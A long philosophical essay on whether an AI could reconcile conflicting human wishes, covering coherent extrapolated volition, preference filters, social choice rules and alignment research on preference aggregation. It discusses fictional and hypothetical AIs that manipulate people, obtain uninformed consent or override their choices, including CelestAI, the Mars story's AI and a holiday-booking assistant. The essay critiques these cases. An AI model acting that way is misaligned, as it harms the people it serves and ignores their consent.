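Copies raise a different problem in the tennis final. Suppose the AI gives Carla a conscious copy of Dana to play against, gives Dana a conscious copy of Carla, and arranges for both originals to win. There are now two winners and two losers instead of one of each, because each copy wants to win as badly as the original does. If the copies aren't conscious, nobody suffers by losing, but neither player has beaten anyone who cared about the result. The AI could also make conscious opponents who don't mind losing, but they would hardly be rivals.

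### What would an artificial lover be owed?

An artificial lover raises the same choice. If it isn't conscious, nobody is there to love Ana. The philosopher John Danaher has argued that a robot could be a friend if it consistently behaved like one. *Against the Possibility of AI-Human Friendship*, published by Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, replies that friendship takes more than behaviour. It gives the example of Ala, who is always kind to Pia, but only because she has high status and he wants to secure his own. Most of us would say Ala is not a good friend, even if Pia never finds out. Similarly, if Ana wants someone to care about her, perfect behaviour from something that cares about nothing will not satisfy her.

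Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his early warnings about superintelligent AI, opposed such partners for another reason. In *Interpersonal Entanglement* (2009), he argued that romance is perhaps the most complicated thing people do, because it ties one mind to another, and that a lover who isn't conscious would turn it into a single-player game. He imagined men and women retreating to their ideal artificial partners and eventually living on opposite sides of the galaxy, which struck him as "kind of sad".

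This argument is about what would be good for humanity, and it may not persuade someone who is lonely now. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he couldn't show that his wish for people to stay together should bind anyone who didn't share it. One reader replied that artificial partners needn't make life simpler, since the world's best chess player might find a computer a more interesting opponent than any human. Yudkowsky suggested instead giving both sexes a few psychological nudges, to their behaviour or their desires, but that would bring back the difficulty of changing what people want.

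He turned to conscious partners the next day, in a short story, "Failed Utopia #4-2". Stephen Grass wakes up on Mars in a healthy, youthful body, beside the most beautiful woman he has ever seen. An AI explains that its creator wanted people to be happy and gave it 107 precautions, including never wanting to lie or tamper with anyone's mind. It has concluded that men and women can't make each other as happy as specially created partners could, so it has sent all the men to Mars and all the women, including Stephen's wife Helen, to a place of their own.

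The AI in the story knows that Stephen objects and that almost everyone wants it dead, but it expects them to be considerably happier in about a week. It cares about how they will feel, whereas Stephen wants Helen. The story is useful here because the AI avoids obvious wrongs, such as altering people's minds or hiding from Stephen what it has done, yet it still gives him a substitute for the person he loves.

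Some readers thought this utopia didn't sound so bad. Another suggested a variation in which the AI breaks up every couple and matches each person with a different human who will make them happier. This plan is still horrible, because Stephen hasn't consented and nobody else can be Helen. Since the new partners are human, this suggests that artificial partners are not the main problem with the original.

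The woman beside him has a grievance too. She came into existence five minutes earlier, already suited to a man who is horrified to meet her. She feels guilty and insists she would never have done this to anyone. If Stephen goes on loving Helen, the AI's attempt to abolish unrequited love will have created another case of it.

*Friendship Is Optimal*, a 2012 story by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, shows how an AI might avoid that. A games company builds an AI called CelestAI to run an online world based on *My Little Pony*, and instructs it to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". According to the story's TV Tropes page, CelestAI learns to upload human minds and gives each person a "shard", a world whose inhabitants it designs largely to suit that person. David, a lonely student, falls for a pony called Butterscotch. After he moves into his shard, CelestAI upgrades her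 into a full mind, keeping most of her history but removing parts such as constant bullying.

Butterscotch and David now want each other. CelestAI didn't have to choose between conflicting wishes, because it made Butterscotch to fit David. With enough computing power, it could do the same for everyone who would accept a new partner. It could also create a town full of admirers for someone who wants to be the most admired pony in town. Of all the proposals here, this comes closest to satisfying everybody, but it does so by adding people whose wishes suit those who already exist.

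It is unclear whether CelestAI has wronged Butterscotch. Making her love David differs from making Ben love Ana, because there was no earlier Butterscotch with other plans for her life. Nobody chooses to be born or picks their temperament, and if she is happy and would rather exist than not, it is hard to say how she has been harmed. However, most people would be appalled by parents who designed a daughter to adore one particular man, even if she grew up happy. The parents would have made her for his benefit and designed her to be satisfied with the result.

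A reasonable minimum would be to treat her as a person with a life of her own. She should be able to learn why she exists, to have friends and interests that have nothing to do with David, and to leave him. An AI that serves everyone would also have to count her preferences. But the more freedom she has to change, the more likely she is to stop wanting David while he still wants her. CelestAI could prevent this by never letting her feelings change, but that would make her more like the automaton that Sartre thought no lover wants.

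CelestAI's treatment of humans isn't a good model either. It must get a person's consent before uploading them, but the consent doesn't have to be informed. It gets a businessman called Lars drunk to make him easier to persuade. Lars then spends a miserable month as a pony before asking CelestAI to alter his mind so that he will enjoy it. He realises too late that CelestAI arranged the month to make him ask. Hardly anyone in the story could be said to have freely chosen this kind of life, though almost everyone ends up contented.

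### Do people accept a substitute they know is artificial?

Millions of people already talk to AI companions, and nearly all of them know they are not talking to a human. AI companions are therefore better evidence than Nozick's machine of what people will knowingly accept.

There is fairly good evidence that AI companions provide some comfort. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned people to different activities. Talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another study, which lasted a week, people felt less lonely after each day's conversation. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the benefit. However, the people in the comparison were strangers, and few people who long for someone in particular would be satisfied by a chat with a stranger.

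Results from longer use are less encouraging. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks, assigning them at random to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who used it more were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with others. The researchers did not assign how long people used it, so loneliness may have caused the heavier use. Every participant had a chatbot, so the study can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

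Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing whether it matters if a human or an AI is responding. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, people described an emotional experience and received a sympathetic reply. An AI had written the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a human had. People found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a person had sent them. Participants who suspected the supposed human had used AI felt less supported. The difference was largest for replies that expressed shared feeling or care, and people who wanted that kind of response tended to choose a human even if it meant waiting.

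People value the same words less when they think nobody meant them. That is some evidence against the idea that they want only the experience, since the replies were identical. Rubin's participants also felt better when they were wrong about who had written to them, which explains why a designer of personal universes would be so tempted to make people forget.

None of these studies selected people for being in love with someone who didn't love them back. Loneliness can ease while the wish for a particular person stays just as strong. To learn about a case like Ana's, researchers would have to offer AI companions to people who had recently been turned down by someone they loved, and ask them some months later whether they still wanted that person.

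## Would people still conflict if they were wiser and better informed?

People sometimes want something only because they are mistaken about it. If Carla wants the title only to impress her father, who has no interest in tennis, she would stop wanting it once she found that out. If most conflicts rested on mistakes like hers, an AI could resolve them by acting on what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.

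In the best-known plan of this kind, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B, so handing him box A would follow his instruction without helping him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition", since Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

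### How would an AI work out what people would want?

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, extends this idea to the whole of humanity. The AI studies people's minds and predicts what they would want if they:

- *knew more*, as when Fred learns which box holds the diamond;
- *thought faster*, so that someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would see a simpler way;
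- *were more the people they wished they were*, so that if Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing, his volition leaves the killing out;
- *had grown up farther together*, because people form their values partly by talking to each other.

The AI does not improve anybody. It predicts what the improved people would want and lets that guide what it does.

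Yudkowsky suggests three rough measures of how far to trust such a prediction. *Spread* is how unpredictable a person's future wishes are. Perhaps Ben would fall for Ana only if they happened to share a long train journey. *Muddle* is how much the person's wishes contradict each other. Ana might lose interest in Ben as soon as he loved her and long for him again as soon as he stopped. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person today. Fred would agree about box B at once, but he might find the wishes of a vastly more intelligent Fred incomprehensible.

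The AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere, meaning that many people strongly agree and no strong disagreement counters them. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so this is not a majority vote. The AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen, and more agreement to steer people into one specific future than to rule one out.

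When the future depends on decisions people have not yet made, the AI leaves their options open. If its predictions become too chaotic, it calls a programmer or shuts down instead of guessing. Yudkowsky says that the AI must never force wishes to cohere, and that humanity may not want anything coherent. He treated all these rules as provisional and had begun to revise them before he finished the text.

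He was fairly hopeful, though, because many disagreements come from factual errors or from impulses that people would rather not have. He also thought that hatreds tend to cancel out, because each side hates the other, whereas the wishes of people like Gandhi, who loved everyone, add up. But Carla and Dana's wishes to win cancel out in the same way, even if they are close friends. And Ana's love differs from Gandhi's because she wants one particular man to love her back.

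### What would wiser finalists want?

Better information might remove some of the finalists' reasons for wanting to win. Dana might learn that the joy of winning would fade within a month, or that her coach would stay with her even if she lost. If she wanted the title only for lasting joy or to keep her coach, the conflict would disappear. But she may know all this and still want to win, because wanting to win a tennis match doesn't require a false belief.

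If both still want to win, a victory for Carla has one strong supporter and one strong opponent. Carla might want it slightly more, but under Yudkowsky's rules, blocking agreement is easier than creating it. So the AI has no mandate to make either of them win.

The two finalists would probably agree about a lot else. Both want the match to go ahead with an honest umpire, and neither wants anyone to drug her opponent. Each might also refuse a victory the AI had arranged. Most spectators would share these wishes, so an AI guided by CEV could keep cheats out and let the finalists play. That seems sensible, but it would not satisfy both players' wish to win.

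### Would a better-informed Ben love Ana?

Whether information would help Ana depends on why she wants Ben. Perhaps she wants a happy marriage and has guessed that Ben is the way to get one. Then the AI could help her by pointing out that she would be happier with someone else. But if she wants Ben himself, no one else would satisfy that preference.

Information could still correct some of Ana's beliefs, such as a false impression that the attraction was mutual. If she learned that Ben would never return her feelings, she might gradually lose interest. Or she might go on loving him without illusions, as Protasi's butler Luigi loves Brigitte Bardot.

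Ben could know everything about Ana and still not love her. Unlike Fred, who is wrong about where the diamond is, Ben need not be wrong about anything. Velleman, Kolodny and Frankfurt disagree about what love is, but knowing more about Ana would not oblige Ben to love her romantically on any of their accounts.

Perhaps Ben wishes he could love Ana, because she is kind and he hates hurting her. If he became the person he wishes he were, he might love her. But Ana wants Ben to love her, and predicting that he would if he were different doesn't satisfy that preference. The AI could satisfy it only by changing Ben, and he might not want a machine to do that, even if he wishes he loved her.

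The prediction may be hard to make without doing harm. To predict how Ben would feel after knowing Ana for ten more years, the AI might have to model him in such detail that the model was conscious, like the copies of Ben considered earlier. Yudkowsky says that a ban on conscious models might limit how accurately the AI could predict individuals, but that the AI might still predict some of the wishes of a whole planet quite reliably.

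If Ben falls in love with Elena, Ana will suffer without having agreed to it. Even so, people around the world would probably agree that Ben should be free to choose whom he loves. Yudkowsky guesses that most people, if they were wiser and better informed, would accept a world in which people can affect each other without consent, because removing that possibility would remove a great deal of human nature.

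### Would wise rivals settle for a compromise?

Goetz worried about people who all want to be on top. One early reader thought that extrapolation would resolve this, because the extrapolated people would understand the problem as well as Goetz did. They would see that they couldn't all have high status and would settle on something else, perhaps filling the lower ranks with artificial people or editing everyone's goals.

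This argument works best when people have little chance of coming first. Suppose 128 equally good players enter a tournament, and each values winning at 1 and losing at 0. Each has a 1 in 128 chance of winning, so the tournament is worth about 0.008 to each player. If the AI could offer every player something she valued at 0.1, they would all do better to take that instead.

If Carla has a 70% chance of winning the final, playing it is worth 0.7 to her and 0.3 to Dana. Dana would gladly accept a shared title worth 0.5 to each of them, but Carla would not. Goetz's reader noticed the same difficulty and added that extrapolation would be terrible for people who already have high status. Carla's advantage is that she is better at tennis, which is a fair reason to win, so becoming wiser would not necessarily make her think it unfair to press that advantage.

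Even if both accepted the shared title, neither would have what she wanted most. People can accept an outcome without getting what they wanted, because it is the best they can realistically expect or because they think the procedure was fair. A voter whose candidate loses may accept the result, and want the next election to follow the same rules, while still wishing her candidate had won. Similarly, Dana can agree to fair rules, lose under them, and think the right player won, which satisfies her wish for a fair match but not her wish to win.

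Editing everyone's goals would remove that remaining disappointment, but it would bring back the problems of changing what people want. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, warn that a machine built to maximise the satisfaction of human desires might rewire people to want only to lie on the ground. One reason is that some of people's current desires conflict, whereas everyone can lie on the ground at once. They recommend starting instead from "ideal preference" theories, which go by what people would want under better conditions. This helps if idealised people would reject the rewiring. But if they would vote to edit everyone's goals as a compromise, the AI would be back to a milder form of rewiring. It would then need to ask the actual Carla, because she hasn't agreed just because the AI predicts that a wiser Carla would.

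### Should some preferences not count?

Some people might remain nasty however well informed they were. Harsanyi wanted society to go by people's "true" preferences, meaning those they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a good state of mind for choosing. But he thought true preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice should not count. He argued that our moral duties to each other rest on goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another. Harsanyi still counted a spiteful person as a member of the moral community and excluded only his spiteful preferences.

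The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin instead distinguished personal preferences, about what I do or get, from external preferences, about what other people do or get, as BLTC Research's *Preference* explains. He wanted to ignore external preferences because they lead to double counting. Suppose Carla and Dana want the last tennis practice court equally badly, and Carla's uncle wants Carla to have it. If the AI adds his preference to hers, Dana loses the court because Carla's uncle favors Carla.

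In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) models how much people care about each other. For two people, Carla and Dana, Dana's overall utility is her own well-being plus a "caring factor" times Carla's well-being. If the factor is positive, Dana is glad when Carla does well. If it is zero, Dana is selfish. If it is negative, Dana gains from Carla's misfortune even when her own life is no better, which Russell calls negative altruism.

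Russell argues that envy works in much the same way as sadism. Suppose Dana doesn't wish Carla any harm, but minds Carla being better off than she is. If *C* and *D* are Carla's and Dana's levels of well-being, Dana's utility is *D* − *k*(*C* − *D*), where *k* is the strength of her envy. This equals (1 + *k*)*D* − *kC*, so Carla's well-being lowers Dana's utility. Pride has the same effect on someone who enjoys being ahead. To illustrate, Russell retells the economist Jeffrey Sachs's story of a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, his animals and one of his children in a flood. The farmer said he was pretty happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children.

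Russell considers giving pride and envy little or no weight, but he has doubts. They are so common that ignoring them could have large effects, and they may be essential to self-esteem. They are also hard to separate from caring. If Dana cares about Carla with a weight of 0.5 but envies her with a weight of 0.3, she will behave much like someone who cares with a weight of 0.2 and feels no envy. To ignore only the envy, a machine would have to treat these two people differently even though they act alike. In the slides for his talk *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2019) simply proposes to "zero out" sadism, pride and envy.

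Here is how the three filters would treat four of the desires in the tennis final and in Ana's case:

| Desire | Harsanyi | Dworkin | Russell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla wants to win | Keeps it | Keeps it | Gives it little or no weight if it comes from pride |
| Carla wants to see Dana lose | Drops it if it comes from malice or envy | Drops it | Gives it little or no weight if it comes from malice, pride or envy |
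| Ana wants Ben to love her | Keeps it | Unclear, since his love is something she gets and something he feels | Keeps it |
| Ana wants Ben to love nobody else | Keeps it, unless it comes from malice or envy towards Elena | Drops it, unless exclusive love is part of what she wants to get | Keeps it, unless it comes from malice or envy towards Elena |

Carla can win only if Dana loses, but wanting to win is different from wanting Dana to lose. Suppose Carla is knocked out in the semi-final and still hopes that Dana loses to someone else. She then wants something more than her own victory. If she would give up some of her prize money to make Dana lose, she has what Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes as a willingness to make others worse off even at a cost to oneself. Harsanyi gives a good reason for an AI to ignore that wish. Dworkin's filter would also exclude the harmless wish of a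 fan who wants Dana to lose only because he supports Carla.

Dworkin's distinction is harder to apply if Carla wants to win *because* Dana would then lose. She wants something for herself, but her reason concerns someone else. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, calls excluding certain preferences "laundering" and treats personal preferences based on external ones as a separate problem within it.

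None of this does much to resolve the conflict in the final. Even if the AI ignores all malice, two friends who wish each other well may still both want to win. Only Russell's filter might exclude that wish, since he counts an Olympic medal among positional goods and says that pride and envy drive people to pursue them. But Carla can badly want to beat Dana and still feel sorry for her afterwards, which doesn't look much like sadism. And giving both players' wishes no weight would only remove them from the AI's calculation, while Dana would be just as disappointed to lose.

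Dworkin's filter gives the wrong kind of reason in Ana's case. The problem with making Ben love her is that he should decide how to live his own life, not that a preference has been counted twice. This is true whether we call her wish personal or external. The filter works better for her wish that Ben love nobody else, if she wants this even though he will never love her. Granting it would restrict Ben and Elena without giving Ana a relationship. But many couples want exclusive love from each other without malice towards anyone, and it would be odd for an AI to ignore that.

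Kind preferences can cause double counting too. Suppose Ana cares about Ben's well-being at 0.8 and he cares about hers at 0.2. If the AI adds up their utilities in Russell's model, Ben's well-being gets a weight of 1.8 and Ana's gets 1.2. The AI would give Ben's well-being 50% more weight only because Ana cares more about him than he does about her. Russell notes that the more caring person will typically end up with less well-being, but he replies that in his model she would be at peace with this, as a parent is with a newborn child. That may be less true of someone whose love is not returned. Dworkin would avoid the problem by ignoring what Ana wants for Ben, but this would also discard her kind wish for him to be happy.

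Yudkowsky refused to build in any filter like these. A programmer who tells the AI to extrapolate compassion but not hatred is relying on her own judgement that compassion is better. He thought this judgement should come out of the extrapolation, along with everyone else's. It might not, and he admitted that if 80% of people remained selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. As a safeguard, he suggested a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve it or stop it.

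### What if the AI acts on a wish you don't have yet?

Extrapolation can also go badly wrong in ordinary life. *The self-unalignment problem* (Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar, 2023) describes a user who asks an AI assistant to choose a nice destination for a holiday with their partner. The assistant simulates years of the user's inner dialogue and concludes that the user is staying in the relationship only out of fear of living alone, and would want to break up after enough reflection. So it books somewhere horrible to provoke a fight.

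Kulveit and Hadshar use the example to show what can happen when an AI serves some of a person's motives and ignores how the person weighs them. Taking requests at face value is also dangerous, because an assistant whose user asks to be more productive might make the user stop caring about friends, family and sport. Kulveit and Hadshar think CEV at least aims at the right problem, but that nobody has defined it precisely enough to build.

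The holiday assistant departs from CEV as Yudkowsky described it. He wanted humanity's shared wishes to set a few background rules, not to manage the details of individual lives. He also thought an AI should be much slower to act on a distant self's requests than on its objections. A future self's regret might then justify a warning about the relationship, but it wouldn't justify the horrible hotel.

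The AI imagined here would not book the hotel either, because that would be manipulation. But it might try something gentler. If it predicted that in ten years Ana would be glad to have given up on Ben, it could suggest a job in another city without mentioning why, and say only true things about the job.

Its prediction might be correct, since it understands Ana perfectly. But a wiser Ana might want any of several things, depending on how she became wiser. After ten years of travelling, she might conclude that Ben had held her back, but after ten years near him, she might decide that their friendship was worth the pain. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about Fred, who would become a different person depending on how his education went. If an AI chose which path of reflection to follow, it would partly be choosing the answer, and if it then steered Ana down that path, it could make its prediction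 come true.

Ana needs a chance to argue. Yudkowsky said people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky did not apply this rule to very powerful AIs. He thought giving Fred a genie that warned him about a fatal wish, then granted it anyway, would be little better than murder. He also thought people should work out their own philosophies, and that an AI which argued with humanity or displayed its reasoning would get in the way.

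Ana isn't asking for anything fatal, and the AI can explain its reasoning about her without telling humanity what to think. It could tell her that it expects her to be happier if she moves away from Ben, and why. She might be grateful and take the job. If she listens and decides to stay, it seems right for the AI to respect her decision, as a friend should, because she may be wasting only her own years.

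## How could an AI weigh one person's gain against another's loss?

If a decision affects only Ana, the AI can advise her and let her decide. But many decisions affect several people who want different things. An AI that aims for the highest total satisfaction then has to compare what one person gains with what another loses.

### Three rules for one post

Suppose Miriam and Omar both want to be head teacher of the same school, and the governors ask the AI to decide. It can appoint either of them or let them share the post. If it does none of these, an outsider gets the job, an outcome both rate at 0. They like each other, so each would rather lose to the other than to an outsider.

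| Arrangement | Miriam's rating | Omar's rating | Sum | Lower rating | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miriam gets the post | 10 | 2 | **12** | 2 | 20 |
| Omar gets the post | 2 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 14 |
| They share it equally | 5 | 5 | 10 | **5** | 25 |
| They share it, and Miriam does more | 7 | 4 | 11 | 4 | **28** |

None of these arrangements is a Pareto improvement on another (a change that at least one person prefers and nobody disprefers), so the AI needs some rule for trading one person's rating against the other's. Three common rules give three different answers:

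- The *utilitarian* rule picks the highest sum, so Miriam gets the post.
- The *worst-off* rule picks the arrangement in which the lower rating is highest, so they share equally.
- The *Nash bargaining* rule, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies what each person gains compared with having no agreement. Here they share the post and Miriam does more.

Multiplying the values people place on an option, instead of adding them, favours balanced outcomes. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an option worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Adding gives a tie, but multiplying ranks the first option higher, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

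Each rule has a drawback. The sum gives no extra weight to Omar, even though he ends up with only 2. The worst-off rule would still split the post equally if Miriam rated having it to herself at 1,000. The Nash rule favours people who have good alternatives. If Miriam had another job offer that she rated at 6, she would gain only 1 from the larger share and 4 from the whole post. The products would then be 1 × 4 = 4 and 4 × 2 = 8, so she would get the whole post.

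The AI could also maximise the sum but guarantee everyone a minimum. With a minimum of 4, it would give Miriam the larger share. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues show in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) that such a guarantee amounts, in their model, to giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the minimum. They tested it on the preferences of 2,387 people about language model answers. Maximising the total left some people worse off than picking answers at random would have. A minimum prevented this but lowered the average.

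In the tennis final, two of the three rules can't choose between the players. If losing is rated 0 and the players can't share the title, the lower rating and the product of the ratings are both 0 whoever wins. The sum favours whichever player wants to win more, but that seems a poor basis for deciding a tennis match.

### Why add at all?

Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up people's utilities, the numbers that represent their preferences. His theorem, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain it, makes three assumptions: everyone's preferences, and the AI's, obey the standard axioms for choosing between gambles; everyone agrees about the probabilities; and the AI prefers one prospect to another whenever every person does. If these hold, the AI must rank prospects by a weighted sum of people's utilities.

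The theorem doesn't determine the weights, but Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal. He reasoned that someone with an equal chance of turning out to be Miriam or Omar would choose the arrangement with the highest average rating, which also has the highest sum. But a cautious person in that position might prefer equal shares to the risk of ending up as Omar with a 2. Harsanyi would reply that the ratings already include people's attitudes to risk.

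### Where would the numbers come from?

An AI could work out Miriam's ratings from the gambles she would accept. If she is indifferent between the larger share and a 70% chance of the whole post (with a 30% chance that an outsider gets it), then the larger share rates 7 on a scale where the whole post is 10 and losing it to an outsider is 0.

Choices between gambles reveal only these proportions. If we doubled all of Omar's ratings, they would describe the same choices, but the utilitarian rule would give him the post, because the total would be 2 + 14 = 16 if he got it and 10 + 4 = 14 if Miriam did. The worst-off rule would switch from equal shares to the arrangement in which Miriam does more. Only the Nash rule's result would stay the same, because every product would double.

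One solution is to put everyone's utilities on the same scale. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) assumes that each person's utilities for the available options add up to 1. This stops anyone from counting for more just because their numbers are bigger. But it also treats someone who barely cares about the outcome as if they cared as much as someone who is desperate.

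Some comparisons seem obvious. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of one person who finds a mask inconvenient and another who will fall seriously ill if the first doesn't wear one. Hardly anyone would doubt that the illness matters more, but the researchers point out that such judgements need a moral justification, which utility theory doesn't provide.

Even an AI that understood Miriam and Omar perfectly would face this problem. Omar may be a calm man who would give up more for the post than Miriam would, while Miriam would cry for longer if she lost. The AI would know both facts and still have to decide whether strength of preference means how much people would sacrifice, how strongly they feel, or something else.

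Today's language models have much less information about how strongly people feel. When people split evenly between two answers, everyone might be nearly indifferent, or the two halves might feel strongly in opposite directions. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person isn't enough to tell these cases apart, but that two are enough under mild assumptions. How long people take to choose may also help distinguish them.

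Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much this missing information could cost. They define a method's *distortion* as the highest average utility that was possible divided by the average it achieves, in the worst case. The size of the loss depends on *β*, which measures how reliably people choose the answer they like more. If each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

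(*β*/2) × (1 + *e*<sup>−*β*</sup>) / (1 − *e*<sup>−*β*</sup>).

Suppose *β* is 5, so that people choosing between the best and worst possible answers pick the best one 99.3% of the time. The formula then gives about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best possible average. One method reaches this limit by finding a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, can do far worse. These are worst cases, and real populations may be much easier to serve.

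It also helps if an AI can give different people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, imagine two equally common types of user, each of whom values only one of two answers. Any single policy achieves an average value of 1/2, but giving each type its own answer achieves 1. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, their method, which takes account of the groups people belong to, reduced distortion in the worst-served group from 1.28 to 1.08. The governors can't do this with the headship, because Miriam's supporters and Omar's supporters must have the same head.

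### Would people exaggerate?

If the AI relies on what people say, the utilitarian rule gives them a reason to exaggerate. Omar could claim to rate the post at 15 instead of 7, which would raise the total for appointing him to 17 and win him the post. Miriam could then claim to rate it at 30. Before long the AI could learn nothing from their ratings except that both want the job.

People can still mislead an AI that learns their preferences by watching them. In a second version of the paper on assistance games, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) consider a robot that watches several people act, infers what each one wants, and tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs. Each person cares only about her own payoff, so she may act as if she likes something more than she does. In a simulation with two people, one could pull the robot towards her own goals by taking a route she would never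 have chosen for its own sake. A computer could find this route quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation offers little protection.

The flaw extends beyond one robot. Fickinger and colleagues draw on a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard about procedures in which each person has a best strategy whatever the others do. Roughly, any such procedure must allow only two outcomes, let a single person choose, or pick at random between procedures of these kinds.

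One way around the theorem is to give people a reason not to pretend. Suppose people benefit directly from what they do while the robot is watching. Someone who pretends to love gardening then has to spend her afternoons gardening. If these direct benefits matter enough compared with what the robot does later, honesty is everyone's best strategy. In a vote among three people on three options, one third of the possible preferences gave a voter reason to consider how the others would vote. When each voter also received the option she voted for, with equal weight, this fell to one ninth.

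Fickinger and colleagues illustrate the point with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. In less than a day, pranksters taught it to make racist remarks. They would have been more careful if Tay had learned from their work accounts, where they could have faced consequences for what they wrote.

The AI could similarly judge how much Omar wants the headship by how many evenings he spends preparing for it. But giving up an evening is harder for someone with small children, just as making a high bid is harder for someone who is poor, so the AI might mistake having more free time for wanting the job more.

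Honest actions can also fail to show how much people like their second choices. Suppose one person rates three options 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another rates them 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but is neither person's favourite. A robot that only saw each person pursue her favourite would not learn that the middle option is the best compromise.

The same problem arises in training language models. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a single dishonest rater can, in the worst case, make the result almost arbitrarily bad. But they also show that any method that never rewards lying will in some cases achieve at most 1/*k* of the best possible total, where *k* is the number of raters.

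One proposal is to use medians, which come close to rewarding honesty under extra assumptions. Suppose three people rate how much they value some feature of an answer as 2, 5 and 7. If the third person says 70 instead, the average jumps from about 4.7 to 25.7, but the median is still 5.

Another remedy is to ignore how strong people's preferences are. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that nobody gains by lying if the AI counts only which side each person is on, or picks one person at random and follows her preference. But strong preferences then count for no more than weak ones. Suppose a plan would bring 10 people a gain of 100 each and 90 people a loss of 1 each. Going ahead would add 910 to the total, but a majority would vote it down, and a randomly chosen person would reject it nine times out of ten. Wojtowicz and colleagues found no pattern this extreme in their four sets of real preferences,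 so the loss from ignoring strength was limited in those cases.

The AI imagined here would detect any exaggeration. But if it always favoured whoever wanted something most, people would have a reason to make themselves want things more. Omar could spend the summer picturing himself as head teacher until he really was desperate for the job, and the AI would then reward him for making himself harder to please.

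### Is this Arrow's theorem?

People often cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem when an AI has to combine conflicting preferences. It concerns procedures that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a single ranking for a group. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains, Arrow set these requirements:

- The procedure works for any rankings people may have.
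- The result is always an ordering, never a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.
- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- No single person's strict preferences always decide the group's.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank A and B.

Arrow proved that no procedure can meet all of these requirements. Majority voting, for example, can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, even when each voter's own ranking is consistent.

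Arrow's theorem doesn't explain why the AI can't satisfy both finalists. The final has only two possible winners, and majority voting meets all of Arrow's requirements when there are two options. If Carla and Dana voted on who should win, they would tie, which is a consistent result, but one of them would still lose the match. Ana's problem doesn't involve voting. Even a flawless way of combining preferences would leave some of them unsatisfied, because incompatible outcomes can't both happen.

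Arrow's theorem also assumes that the procedure uses only people's rankings of the options. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, suggests that AI systems may escape the theorem because they may be able to compare preferences between people. If people's utilities can be compared, adding them up avoids cycles, respects unanimity and gives nobody the power to dictate the outcome. Eckersley also traces Arrow's result to the need to give people an incentive to be honest, but that is a requirement of Gibbard's theorem, not Arrow's.

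### Could the AI draw lots?

If Miriam and Omar are equally good candidates, the AI could toss a coin. Suppose they can't share the post, and each values getting it at 1 and losing it at 0. Appointing Miriam outright gives a total of 1, and tossing a coin gives the same total on average. The two options are therefore equally good under the utilitarian rule, but many people would think the coin fairer.

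The economist Peter Diamond used an example like this against Harsanyi in 1967. If the AI simply appoints Miriam, Omar never has a chance, whereas a coin flip gives him one. Diamond concluded that a group can reasonably prefer a lottery to either of two equally good outcomes, which Harsanyi's axioms rule out. A utilitarian could reply that Omar would resent being passed over without a chance, and that counting his resentment makes the coin flip better overall. But the coin flip seems fairer even if Omar wouldn't resent being passed over.

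The philosopher John Broome argued in "Fairness" (1990) that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When two people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, giving it to neither would treat them equally but waste it. A lottery at least gives them equal chances. If Miriam is the better candidate, her claim may be stronger, and the pupils also have an interest in her getting the job.

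A lottery also gives nobody a reason to exaggerate, since the coin toss doesn't depend on how badly Omar wants the post, but it still satisfies only one of them.

In sport, a lottery can award a place or a trophy but not a victory on merit. In 1968, Italy reached the final of football's European Championship by winning a coin toss after a goalless draw with the Soviet Union, but that didn't mean Italy had outplayed the Soviet team. Similarly, if rain washed out the tennis final, the organisers could toss a coin for the cup, and Carla might be glad to have it even though she wouldn't have beaten Dana.

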